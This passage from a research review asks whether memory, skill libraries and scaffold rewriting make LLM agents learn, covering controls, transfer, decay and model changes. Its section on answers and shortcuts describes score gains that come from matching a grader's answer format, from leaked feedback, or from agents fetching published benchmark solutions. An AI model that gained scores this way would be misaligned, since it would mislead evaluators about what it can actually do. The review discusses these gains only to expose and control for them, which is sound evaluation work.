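Choosing among finished systems creates the same bias. Jayaram and colleagues built the agents' memories from separate training tasks but compared several settings on the test tasks. For gpt-oss-120b, they had decided in advance to supply every lesson, which gained 11.3 points. The best of four settings gained 15.5. They report both figures, and the lower one is the safer estimate.

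### The same compute without learning

In the experiments on reflection, a plain retry sometimes worked as well as a retry with written advice. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also compared scaffold rewriting with plain retries in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They gave each method five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table shows the average success rate of three models, with and without access to the benchmark's tests.

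| Use of the budget | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five successive attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| One scaffold rewritten for all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| A scaffold rewritten separately for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |

Without tests, the model had to choose among its five independent attempts itself, which still worked better than rewriting a shared scaffold. Independent attempts have an advantage in the right-hand column, because the tests identified a successful attempt whenever there was one. When Wang and colleagues gave every method credit for a success in any of its five attempts, independent attempts stayed at 82.0%, the shared scaffold reached 79.0%, separately rewritten scaffolds 85.6% and successive attempts 87.1%.

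The comparison favours simple retries in one way. Rewriting a scaffold costs money once, and the result can then serve thousands of tasks, while a user pays for extra attempts every time. The scaffold would therefore be the better investment if it also helped on new tasks. To check this, Wang and colleagues rewrote scaffolds using 45 training tasks, chose among them with 10 more and tested the winners on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the rewriting.

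Rewriting did much better in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Wang and colleagues started from a strong human-designed scaffold with its memory functions switched off, and gave each agent 2,000 actions. One version could only build on its earlier attempts, while another could also rewrite its memory, skills and tools as it played. The score reflects how much of a game the agent completes and how efficiently it plays compared with people.

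| Model | Building on earlier attempts | Rewriting memory only | Rewriting memory, skills and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

The gains of 34.2 and 17.1 points are good evidence of learning within a game, because extra actions don't explain them. The agents may still have used different amounts of text, since the limit applied to actions. On a second set of games, with a 12-hour limit, the gains were 6.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.9 for GPT-5.4. Wang and colleagues suggest that these games leave more room for improvement than Terminal-Bench, depend more on adapting to something new and give more detailed feedback.

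Memory also makes the model's input longer, which can change the model's behaviour regardless of what the added text contains. *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (2026) tests this with a placebo in a simulated merging task. The researchers gave a driving agent irrelevant text of the same length as the material supplied by one memory system. With this text, the agent scored 0.800, significantly better than with no added text and better than with either of two memory systems. An improvement over a prompt without memory therefore doesn't prove that the agent used the content of its memory.

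### Answers and shortcuts from the test

Some experiments give an agent the correct answers as it works. In *Use and Disuse* (2026), agents on one benchmark see the reference answer after each prediction and can carry what they learn into later tasks. This is a fair model of work in which someone corrects every mistake. The paper compares its system with six other memory systems and with an agent that has no memory. The agent without memory can't carry the corrections forward, so the gain over it measures the combined value of the answers and the method for storing them.

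*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) tested its agent with and without an optional memory that used graders' feedback on finished tasks. Rival systems didn't receive this feedback. On one benchmark, the agent led its strongest rival by 3.90 points with the memory and 1.94 without it, so about half of the lead depended on the extra feedback. On another benchmark, the memory made almost no difference.

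Scaffold rewriting can also raise scores by learning from the test itself. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier experiments rewrote scaffolds using the same Terminal-Bench tests that determined the final score. In their own experiments, they used a rewriting system called AHE, which normally includes an agent that looks online for scaffolds already tuned to the benchmark. They switched that agent off because finding someone else's solution does not count as learning from experience.

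Graders can create shortcuts even when no answers leak. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest reported gains on twelve benchmarks. They read the improved prompts and skills, picked the one sentence that seemed most responsible for each gain, and added only that sentence to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, the added sentence reproduced a median of 90% of the gain. It typically told the agent to use the one answer format that the grader accepted.

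After the researchers repaired the graders, for example by accepting correct answers in any format, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. In these cases the models could often do the tasks from the start, but the original graders didn't give them credit. An assessor relying on the original scores would have underestimated the models, even though the later gain involved little learning.

Near-duplicate tasks are another possible leak. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, each with several variants of the same errand. An agent that solves one variant and remembers the steps may need to change only a few details to solve the next. Jayaram and colleagues avoided this by building memories only from the separate training and development tasks. ALFWorld has the same problem because it has only a few types of task. Such gains may help someone with repetitive work, but they are weak evidence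 of improvement on unfamiliar tasks. None of these experiments measured how much of the gain came from near-duplicates.

A benchmark is contaminated if its tasks or solutions were in the model's training data. Contamination affects scores more than it affects the gain from memory, because the model has the same advantage with and without memory. It could even hide a gain by leaving less room for improvement. A clearer danger is that an agent with internet access might find a published solution and save it. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) looked for signs of contamination in nine agent configurations from a public leaderboard. Its main comparison was inconclusive, and it doesn't claim that any scores were inflated.

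### Controls that would isolate learning

Each of these explanations calls for a different control, and researchers have used all of them in at least one experiment.

| Control | What it rules out | Studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| The same model and scaffold without memory | A better starting point | Ye and colleagues; Xue and colleagues; Asawa and colleagues |
| Equal budgets, including plain retries | Extra compute | Wang and colleagues; Olausson and colleagues; Gideoni and colleagues |
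| A placebo, such as irrelevant text or randomly chosen edits | Effects of a longer prompt or extra processing | *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*; Moll and colleagues |
| A final test on tasks the search never used | Lucky selection and fitting to the test | Hu and Tang; Wang and colleagues; Darzi and colleagues; Srikanth and colleagues |
| Several runs, each rebuilding the memory or scaffold | Chance | Zeng and colleagues; Ye and colleagues; Darzi and colleagues |
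| Several task orders | A helpful sequence | Ye and colleagues |
| The same feedback for every system | Leaked answers | *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*; Chen, Bai and Yuille |
| A repaired grader | Formatting tricks and other shortcuts | Zeng and colleagues |

No study appears in every row. Darzi and colleagues have some of the best evidence for scaffold rewriting, because they repeated their searches and tested on new tasks. They found gains of 3.7 to 7.8 points. GRASP scored 21.6 points higher than a version of itself that chose edits at random, so much of its gain came from using the test results to choose edits. AIDE² used both fixed budgets and hidden test data.

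Readers can't always tell from a paper which controls a study used. For *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), coders classified studies of self-improvement by their controls. They agreed on whether a study had included a budget-matched comparison only 67% of the time. Their kappa was 0.25, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The most important control depends on the size of the reported gain. A lucky run can produce a gain of three or four points, so the first control is to repeat the runs. A gain of 20 points is unlikely to be run-to-run noise alone, but it could still come from an unfair baseline, leaked feedback or a grading shortcut. For a gain that large, an easy first check is to give the original agent one sentence about the answer format.

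## Do the gains carry over to new tasks and other models?

Testing on unseen tasks guards against keeping changes that scored well by luck. It also shows whether a skill or memory helps with work the agent hasn't done before, which is what most users want. In the most direct comparison, about half of the gain from practice carried over to new tasks of the same kind. Gains can also carry over to a different model, though fewer experiments have tested this.

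### How much of a training gain survives

Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, compared six ways of writing a skill, five of which keep rewriting it after practice. All six used the same agent, the same model (Qwen3-Coder-480B) and the same tasks from six benchmarks. On most benchmarks, each method practised on 40 training tasks, chose its final skill with the help of 20 others and then faced up to 40 test tasks of the same kind. The researchers measured

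retention = gain on the test tasks − gain on the training tasks,

where each gain is the score with the skill minus the score without it. On SpreadsheetBench, where agents edit spreadsheets, the agent without a skill scored 42.5% on the training tasks but only 27.5% on the harder test tasks. A method called EvoSkill raised these scores to 60.0% and 30.0%. Its gains were therefore 17.5 and 2.5 points, and its retention was −15.0. Comparing 60.0% directly with 30.0% would have made the loss look twice as large.

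Piao and colleagues call a skill overfit if it improves the training score but has negative retention. Of the 36 final skills, 21 improved the training score. On the test tasks, five of these kept the whole improvement, thirteen kept part of it and three kept none.

| Benchmark | Skills that gained in training | Average training gain | Average test gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 6 | 13.8 points | 4.6 points |
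| SWE-bench Verified | 6 | 7.5 points | 3.3 points |
| HealthBench (clinicians' questions) | 6 | 7.2 points | 6.7 points |
| The other three benchmarks | 3 | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |
| All | 21 | 8.4 points | 4.5 points |

Overfitting probably explains only part of the drop. Some of the 21 skills will have gained in training by chance, and those gains won't carry over to the test tasks. The test sets are also small, so a single task moves a score by at least 2.5 points on most of these benchmarks.

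The HealthBench skills kept almost all of their gain on questions from medical specialties that the training questions didn't cover. The SWE-bench skills kept less than half of theirs on code repositories that weren't in the training tasks. One possible reason is that every HealthBench question required the same procedure of searching the literature, choosing sources and writing an answer, but six benchmarks are too few to be sure.

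### How a rule for some tasks becomes a rule for all

In one benchmark, agents write R programs to analyse biomedical data. A method called SkillOpt had produced a skill with an instruction to create summary files when required. In the ninth round of practice, SkillOpt changed the instruction to "always create" them, for all tasks. The training score rose by 5 points, but the test score fell by 5.

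An edit from the second round of the same run had added general checks, such as confirming the number of rows and columns. It raised the training score by only 2.5 points but the test score by 10. Choosing between the two edits by training score would have favoured the harmful one. Other overfit skills referred to column names or an output file from the training tasks as if every task had them.

Piao and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rate the skills from their text alone. In 108 of 126 pairs of finished skills for the same benchmark, the higher-rated skill also had the higher test score. The model was much worse at predicting the effect of single edits. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with the real effect on SpreadsheetBench and about zero on the R tasks, and it rated both of the edits above as harmful. Reading a finished skill is therefore a quick way to spot overfitting, but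 deciding whether to keep an edit still takes a trial run.

The researchers designed their own method, GSO, to prevent overfitting by never reusing a skill. It keeps only a guide on how to write skills. For each task, the model reads the guide and the task's files, writes a new skill and discards it afterwards, so a column name from one spreadsheet can't end up in the instructions for the next. GSO changes one part of the guide at a time and, on most benchmarks, keeps the change only if it fixes more than twice as many validation tasks as it breaks.

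GSO had the highest test score on all six benchmarks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points. Less overfitting may explain only part of this lead, because GSO could also check its output and retry once on each test task, and the other methods could not. On five of the six benchmarks, GSO gained more on the test tasks than on the training tasks. Lessons from the training tasks should not help more on other tasks than on the training tasks themselves, so the test gains probably come partly from something besides transfer, such as the retry or chance.

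### Practice on one task or on several

*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer with AFTER, a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks from six technology jobs. In one experiment, five systems started from human-written skills for PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations, and revised them after practice on one task or five. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of automatic checks passed.

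| System | One practice task: training | One practice task: test | Five practice tasks: training | Five practice tasks: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSkill | +14.9 | −2.7 | −5.7 | −3.9 |
| MemP | +13.9 | +2.5 | +7.3 | 0.0 |
| Hermes | +3.6 | −1.4 | +3.7 | +18.0 |
| Codex | −1.7 | +0.4 | −2.5 | +8.3 |
| Memento-Skills | −12.7 | +0.1 | +3.8 | +2.0 |

In the two cases with the largest training gains, 14.9 and 13.9 points, test scores changed by −2.7 and +2.5 points. Practicing on one task did not raise test scores on average, while practicing on five raised them by 4.9 points, with most of that gain coming from Hermes. Belikova and colleagues then tried four ways of revising the presentation and spreadsheet skills. In all eight comparisons, test scores were higher after practice on five tasks than after practice on one, by 5.5 to 30.7 points. Each comparison used only three test tasks, so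 the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

A skill that helps with one job can also hurt performance on another. After practice on project managers' tasks, the PDF skill raised the score on other tasks for project managers by 11.7 points. The equivalent gain for data scientists was 6.2 points. When the researchers used each version of the skill on the other job's tasks, scores fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers mostly need summaries for executives, while data scientists need to extract data.

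One remedy is to store the skills for each type of task separately. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a code-repair agent that faced several recurring types of task. In one comparison with the same set of skills, supplying only those learned on the current type of task raised the agent's average score from 0.713 to 0.816. In 27 further runs with the tasks in random order, an agent with separate memories scored 0.063 higher than one with a shared memory and 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory, so the shared memory was slightly worse than no learning. Separating skills this way requires knowing which type of task the agent faces.

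### SkillPivot: gains on practised and unpractised groups

Feng, Wang and Sun (2026) report in *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* that skills improved by their system, SkillPivot, generalise across groups of tasks. To look for the step where a failed attempt stopped making progress, the system scores each step on whether the tool call worked, whether the result came closer in meaning to the correct answer and whether the agent was repeating itself. A larger model then takes over from that step. If it succeeds, SkillPivot compares the failed and successful endings and writes a short addition to the skill. Another model call checks that the addition doesn't damage existing rules.

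Feng and colleagues divided ToolQA, a set of questions that agents answer with tools, into six groups of 238. SkillPivot practised on one group at a time, and the researchers tested its skills on all six groups each time. The average score rose from 53.2% to 59.4%, but by then SkillPivot had practised on every group. The results look less favourable when the published scores for practised and unpractised groups are separated.

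| Groups practised so far | Average gain on those groups | Average gain on the other groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 points | 1.2 points |
| 2 | 2.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 3 | 3.8 points | 4.5 points |
| 4 | 5.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 0.2 points |
| 6 | 6.2 points | none left |

The skills transferred to some extent. After practice on three groups, they helped as much on the unpractised groups as on the practised ones. But further practice kept raising scores only on groups that the system had already seen, and after five groups the gain on the sixth was within the variation between runs. On WildClawBench, another agent benchmark, the system practised on the complete test set in each of six rounds, so its 38.7-point gain, from 34.4% to 73.0%, is not evidence of transfer to new tasks.

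### What the tasks have in common

Memory can help with a new task only if that task shares something with earlier ones. *AgentCL*, a 2026 framework for testing continual learning, deliberately builds sequences in which later tasks reuse partial solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones. *AgentCL* reports that good and bad memory designs were hard to tell apart in ordinary sequences, which don't guarantee such reuse.

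A small gain on an ordinary benchmark is therefore ambiguous, because the memory may have been poor or the tasks may have had little in common. Controlled sequences of tasks rule out the second explanation, which is why Asawa and colleagues built hidden structure into their tasks. However, the resulting gains apply only to work with similar overlap. *AdMem* (2026) adds that material from earlier tasks can confuse an agent more than it helps.

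### Taking skills to another model

In *SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent taught itself to use SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. One model call looked for gaps in the agent's abilities and proposed a task, another wrote and ran the simulation, and a third checked the results. After about 80 hours of running time, the agent had written 150 skills and 153 pages of notes. One skill gives emergency vehicles priority at traffic lights.

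The researchers then tested three models on two held-out sets of 40 tasks. The largest gain was 25 points, or ten tasks out of 40, but the memory did not help every model. This is a little surprising, because the simulator behaves the same way for every model. The memory may not help a model that already knows what a page contains, fails to pick the right page from its short description, or has trouble following the instructions.

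Other results are more encouraging. Feng and colleagues gave skills from one round of SkillPivot to five models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and all five improved on ToolQA. Since the skills also came from ToolQA, this is better evidence of transfer between models than of transfer to new tasks. A small model also benefited from a larger model's advice in the Daedalus experiments.

Belikova and colleagues compared two versions of each skill across 13 models, before any practice. Most human-written versions covered a narrow task, such as converting an unfamiliar database to another format. The versions written by a language model were broader references, covering topics such as many kinds of database query. The broad versions raised the share of tasks fully solved for 12 of the 13 models, by 0.9 to 5.3 points. The narrow ones helped nine models and lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's score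 by 4.5 points. The gains from the broad versions are small, and each model had only one call and no tools, but the consistency of those gains suggests that broad instructions work for most models.

### Facts about the environment or habits of one model

SkillPivot's additions included advice to try another date format when a search returned nothing. This would help any model that didn't already do it, because the databases process every model's queries in the same way. A reminder to stop repeating a failed command is useful only for models that tend to do that, and may slow others down.

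Records from several models can help to separate the two kinds of advice. Belikova and colleagues found that skills built from one model's records led to test scores of 36.0% to 59.4%, while skills built from several models' records together led to 73.1%. A plausible explanation is that a mistake common to several models usually reflects something difficult about the task, while a mistake peculiar to one model is little guide to what the others need. Records from weaker models also produced better skills than records from stronger ones, perhaps because the weaker models' failures showed more of what can go wrong.

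The Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffolds show the same contrast. The scaffold from the SWE-bench search also helped other models, while the one from the Polyglot search helped hardly any model except o3-mini.

Gains are most likely to carry over to a new task when the stored material describes something the task shares with earlier ones and includes guidance on when it applies. For a new model to benefit, it must also lack that knowledge and be able to use it. A direct test would compare the new model's performance on unseen tasks with no library, with the old model's library, and with a library built from its own practice. If the old model's library produced most of the gain that the new model's own library did, the material would mainly be about the environment, whereas if it produced little, the material would mostly be corrections for the old model's habits.

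## Do the gains last as memory grows and conditions change?

A memory that helps with new tasks today may help less after hundreds more updates, or after the facts it records have changed. Most experiments measure the gain once, soon after the agent has built its memory. Longer experiments often find that the gain rises and then shrinks, and in some cases the agent ends up performing worse than it would without memory. Much of the decline seems to come from how models rewrite what they have stored.

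### Gains that peak and then decline

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tracked how useful a memory was as the agent kept updating it, focusing on consolidation, the rewriting of past attempts into shorter lessons. On ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science tasks, the score peaked after about 20 updates and then fell until the runs ended at 100 updates, sometimes to below the score without memory. On WebShop, Agent Workflow Memory raised the success rate from 20% to 64% with 8 examples, but with 128 examples the rate was back at 20%.

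The pattern was similar for stronger models that managed their own memories. A coding agent worked through 400 steps of ARC-AGI Stream, a sequence of generated puzzles with known solutions, and could freely revise or delete its notes. The table shows accuracy on 50 test puzzles.

| Model | Without memory | Highest score (step) | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% (32) | 68% |
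| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% (64) | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% (64) | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% (128) | 18% |

Each peak is partly luck, so measuring from it exaggerates both the rise and the fall. GPT-5.5's rise to 80% came from solving one extra puzzle, and each score has a sampling error of five to seven points. Comparing the first column with the last avoids this problem. Two models finished 10 points below their scores without memory, one finished level, and Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above. These runs are therefore better evidence that the early gains faded than that memory did lasting harm.

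### Failing on puzzles the model had already solved

Zhang and colleagues also took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model went through them again with the correct solutions available and rewrote its memory after each one. After ten rounds it solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%). When it wrote its memory in one pass over all the solutions, it still solved nearly all of them.

The starting score of 100% is partly due to selection, since a model usually does a little worse on a second try at puzzles it happened to solve. In ten repeats of the experiment, the model averaged 70.0% with the memory written in one pass and 55.8% with the memory it kept rewriting. A larger test used the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory in at least half of ten runs.

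| Memory | Average success | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| After one round | 55.1% | 22 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

The average fell by 20 points over ten rounds, far more than it varied between runs. After the first round, the average had hardly changed, but the model never solved 11 of the 33 puzzles, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The memory had made the model more reliable on some puzzles while leading it away from the solution to others.

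### How rewriting damages a memory

Zhang and colleagues found three faults in the rewritten memories. The first is misgrouping, where the model merges lessons from tasks that have little in common. Zhang's web summary, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, shows an entry for one kind of puzzle that includes steps from two other kinds. ARC-AGI Stream has only six kinds of puzzle. A model that was free to organise its own memory could tell them apart, but it needed 568 examples before it had saved some of every kind.

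Another fault is overgeneralisation, where a rewrite drops the conditions under which a lesson applies. One ScienceWorld entry recommended a lighter, fire or oven for changing the state of a substance, although many such tasks require cooling. The third fault is overfitting, as when an agent that had seen only one kind of puzzle failed on small variations of it.

Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its memory after each puzzle, to find out which part of the process causes the damage.

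| What the agent does | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Works without memory | 38.6% |
| Adds lessons and rewrites old ones | 43.2% |
| Adds lessons but can't change old ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons but can't edit them | 64.0% |
| Adds lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the original solutions | 76.6% |

Editing old lessons and seeing them while writing new ones both lower the score, since an early mistake can affect every later lesson. The remaining gap between 70.0% and 76.6% suggests that some information is lost when the model first summarises a solution. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the three restricted versions have no published error margins, and hiding the old lessons didn't help when the agent updated its memory after every eight puzzles.

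Updating the memory less often reduced the damage. When the model consolidated 32 puzzles at a time instead of one, its final score was 59.0% rather than 43.2%. Telling the model to treat the memory as a tentative hint also recovered part of the loss. Padding the input with other puzzles to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points, so input length was not the main cause of the loss.

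### Keeping the original records

Agents that kept logs of their attempts often did better than agents that turned the same attempts into lessons. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini solved 51.6% of tasks without memory and 91.1% with all the logs in its input. With methods that turn attempts into lessons, it solved 75.3% (ACE), 69.1% (Agent Workflow Memory) and 57.1% (Dynamic Cheatsheet). Asawa and colleagues had also found that a full history was hard to beat.

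Original records did not always work better. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 68% without memory, 66% with all the logs and 74% with ACE. ARC-AGI Stream also suits original records unusually well because its test puzzles are of the same kinds as the saved ones, so the agent may only need to change a few lines of a saved program.

Later updates can't distort a log. But logs keep growing, so Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually have to summarise them. They recommend summarising selectively and keeping the originals, so that a faulty lesson doesn't replace the evidence behind it.

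### Expert skills after thirty rewrites

Skills written by people can deteriorate in the same way. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models to find problems in skills written by experts and improve them, thirty times in a row. The models saw the skill and a one-sentence description of its topic, but no tasks or test results. Each model then used the skills it had rewritten.

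Repeatedly rewriting the skills lowered the average score on SkillsBench from 40.2% to 25.7%, and about half of that loss came from the first rewrite. On LogicBench, a set of reasoning questions, agents scored no higher with the rewritten skills than with no skills. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical calculations, they scored slightly lower with the rewritten skills than with none.

Guo and colleagues suspected that the models were replacing the experts' knowledge with what they would have written anyway. They had each model write its own ten skills on every topic, then split the expert skills into items such as paragraphs, list entries and blocks of code. After thirty rounds, 84.2% of the expert items that also appeared in all ten of the model's own skills had survived, compared with 23.1% of those that appeared in none. This matches Zhang's explanation that specific details are the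 most likely to drop out because they are what the model is least likely to write.

The researchers then put lost items back into the rewritten skills, after removing any altered versions of them.

| Version of the skills | SkillsBench | LogicBench | MedCalc-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.2% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7% | 71.4% | 78.7% |
| With lost items the model had also written itself | 30.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
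| With lost items only the expert had supplied | 34.5% | 80.4% | 83.1% |
| With all lost items | 35.8% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

On SkillsBench, adding the items that only the expert had supplied recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 points lost, twice as much as adding the other items alone. Adding the other items too recovered only 1.3 more points, so the amount of text can't explain the recovery. This is good evidence that losing the expert's specific knowledge caused much of the decline.

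Thirty blind rewrites are an extreme test, but a single rewrite lowered scores by an average of 7.1 points, and Guo and colleagues note that the Hermes agent by default edits its skills without testing them. They also tried leaving the text unchanged, marking the items that only the expert had supplied, and adding a note asking the agent to follow them closely. This raised the average SkillsBench score by 4.8 points, although the smallest gain, 1.1 points, amounts to one task.

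### Moving from one kind of task to another

An agent that never rewrites its memory can still lose access to what it has learned. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) gave an agent 200 tasks of one kind followed by 200 of another. In ALFWorld, for example, it first put objects in places and then had to clean them before putting them away. In BabyAI, a simple grid world, it first reached objects, picked them up or opened doors, and then searched for objects.

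The researchers compared full logs with short lessons. The table shows success on the second kind of task.

| Environment and memory | No memory | After practising only the second kind | After practising the first kind, then the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, full logs | 54% | 80.5% | 71.0% |
| ALFWorld, lessons | 54% | 65.5% | 72.0% |
| BabyAI, full logs | 49% | 53.5% | 46.0% |
| BabyAI, lessons | 49% | 46.0% | 55.0% |

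Earlier experience lowered the score when it was stored as logs but raised it when stored as lessons. A log of putting a bowl on the fridge contains no cleaning step, so an agent that copies it will fail if the bowl has to be clean. A lesson such as checking countertops first works for both kinds of task. The ALFWorld agent with logs still finished far above its score without memory and within a point of the agent with lessons.

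These results seem to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that logs work better. One likely reason is that Hu and colleagues' agent received a single retrieved log per task, which might be the wrong one, while Zhang and colleagues put all the logs in the input.

New experience also changed scores on old tasks. The largest loss was 10 points, in BabyAI, when the agent stored each lesson separately and then practised finding objects. The practice produced many nearly identical lessons, and memory searches tended to return those instead of older, more useful ones. The same design had gained the most from earlier experience, 15 points, but only because it started at 32%, and its final score of 47% was below the score without memory. With two runs per condition, differences of a few points could be chance.

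### Errors that spread through memory

A wrong answer saved in memory can lead to more wrong answers. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new task closely resembles one in memory, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the saved output. If the saved output was wrong, the agent repeats the mistake and may then store it again.

A simple calculation shows how the errors can build up. Suppose an agent solves a task incorrectly 20% of the time when it works alone, but follows a saved answer in 80% of cases. If it always applied saved answers correctly, the share of wrong answers in memory would stay at 20%. Now suppose it also misapplies 5% of the correct answers it follows. The share of wrong answers, x, then settles where

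x = 0.8 × (x + 0.05 × (1 − x)) + 0.2 × 0.2,

which gives x = 33%. Small mistakes in copying have raised the error rate by two thirds, because each one becomes an example for later tasks.

Correct answers can also mislead an agent if the way they solve one task doesn't suit the next. Xiong and colleagues therefore judge a saved record by how well the agent does on later tasks that use it, much as Sarukkai and colleagues scored saved attempts. An earlier version of their paper, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), reports that choosing carefully what to add and delete improved three agents by an average of 10 percentage points over simpler rules. The method works only if the agent finds out whether its later attempts succeeded.

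### When facts, tools or models change

Even an accurate memory becomes wrong when the facts it records change. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) built AgingBench to test this and other causes of decline, using 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions. They inserted facts, such as a user's budget or a decision about a project, into generated conversations. In later sessions, some facts changed, and similar facts about other people or projects accumulated. In the main experiments, the researchers questioned the agent at ten points from session 8 to session 50.

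The table shows results for Claude Haiku 5.5 with five of the ten memory systems. Lower numbers are better.

| Memory | Facts missing from memory at the end | Drop in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the original conversations | 0% | 29 points | 56% |
| A running summary | 60% | 24 points | 35% |
| A consolidated memory | 88% | 23 points | 13% |
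| Notes the agent manages itself | 1% | 3 points | 4% |
| SimpleMem, which extracts and retrieves short memories | 0% | 4 points | 6% |

Keeping the original conversations prevented facts from disappearing, but the search often returned an outdated value or one that belonged to someone else. The consolidated memory was better at tracking changes but lost most facts. Raw records are therefore safest when old information stays true and the model can see all of it.

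The last two systems, however, lost little over 50 sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5. The choice of model made a large difference. With the older gpt-4o-mini, the self-managed notes lost 76% of the facts. Questions about how often something had changed remained difficult even with the full history in the input.

Users may not notice the decline. Agents that searched the original conversations rarely said they didn't know, and increasingly answered with a detail that belonged to someone else. They also did worse when a request depended on a fact without directly asking for it, such as an instruction to email "my gym". In most of these failures the agent still wrote a draft that looked complete, and it asked the user for the missing information in only a minority of its wrong replies.

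Replacing the model can cause losses too. At session 30, Zhu and colleagues switched the model that maintained the memory but kept the same model for answering questions. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a consolidated memory from Haiku 4.5, the share of stored facts that survived was 64 percentage points lower than without the switch. The newer model kept fewer facts in this kind of memory. Systems that searched stored conversations were hardly affected.

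AgingBench changes facts and models but not the agent's tools. In deployment, a saved routine can fail because a website has moved a button or a program has renamed an option. Continual Learning Bench tests a similar change by renaming database tables halfway through, but its sequence is only 40 questions long. Guo and colleagues list outdated tools among the reasons for updating skills, and their results suggest that a model should test an updated skill before replacing the old one.

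### Six weeks of computational chemistry

Jiang, Navet and colleagues (2026), in *Magnolia*, describe an agent with a long-term memory that assists with real chemistry research. They used it in four projects, with 317 tracked runs. The longest project, on predicting how short peptides bind to a protein, lasted six weeks. The memory has three levels. The agent saves provisional notes from each session. A note becomes a confirmed entry when a researcher approves it, or automatically if it recurs with high confidence and doesn't conflict with other entries. Researchers can then turn confirmed entries into rules that the agent loads at the start of every session. The four projects produced 116 confirmed entries and four rules.

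Jiang and colleagues tested the memory by repeating four tasks from these projects with and without it, using two models. On ten checks of a docking configuration, all four runs with memory scored 10, while the runs without it scored between 1 and 4. On another task, which had 13 items, runs scored 12 or 13 with memory and 0 or 1 without it. The researchers took the correct answers from the memory itself, so these tests show that the agent could retrieve and use the project's conventions. They don't measure whether memory led to better chemistry or saved time.

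The agent's memory also went wrong during the campaign. One entry contained an outdated setting, which the agent repeated until someone corrected the entry. In another case, a batch of jobs ran out of computer memory because the agent hadn't requested the standard amount, which the team had established only the day before. Another entry recorded that docking at a predicted binding site gave better scores than docking at the site identified by experiments. The researchers later learned from a revised preprint and a crystal structure that the predicted site was wrong.

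Human review seems to have helped. None of the four types of error covered by a rule appeared in the records again once the rule was in place, while 19 of the other 24 types recurred at least once. But researchers chose to make rules for errors they already knew how to fix, so those errors may also have been the easiest to prevent. A rule written for an old version of a program also stays in force until someone changes it.

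### Short experiments and long deployments

Even the longer experiments are short compared with months of deployment. An agent that handles 20 tasks each working day would finish Hu and colleagues' two sets of practice tasks in four weeks. PAST-Bench averages about eight sessions per scenario. AgingBench's longest runs cover 200 sessions, but their conversations total only about 444,000 tokens, and a generator controls what changes and when. Jiang and colleagues have not tested Magnolia at the scale of 10,000 runs.

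The four models in Zhang and colleagues' 400-step test peaked between steps 32 and 128. A study that stopped after 50 or 100 tasks could therefore have reported a gain just before it began to shrink. To test whether a gain lasts, researchers need to compare the agent with its stateless baseline repeatedly, well past that point, while tools and facts change. They need to rerun the baseline each time because a change in the environment can also make the tasks harder for an agent without memory.

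## Do the gains shrink as base models get stronger?

A memory or scaffold can also lose its value when a better model no longer needs it. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first, but that general methods able to use more computing power work better in the long run. This suggests that better models will eventually do without the memories and scaffolds that agents now rely on. So far, this has happened with some kinds of help but not with others.

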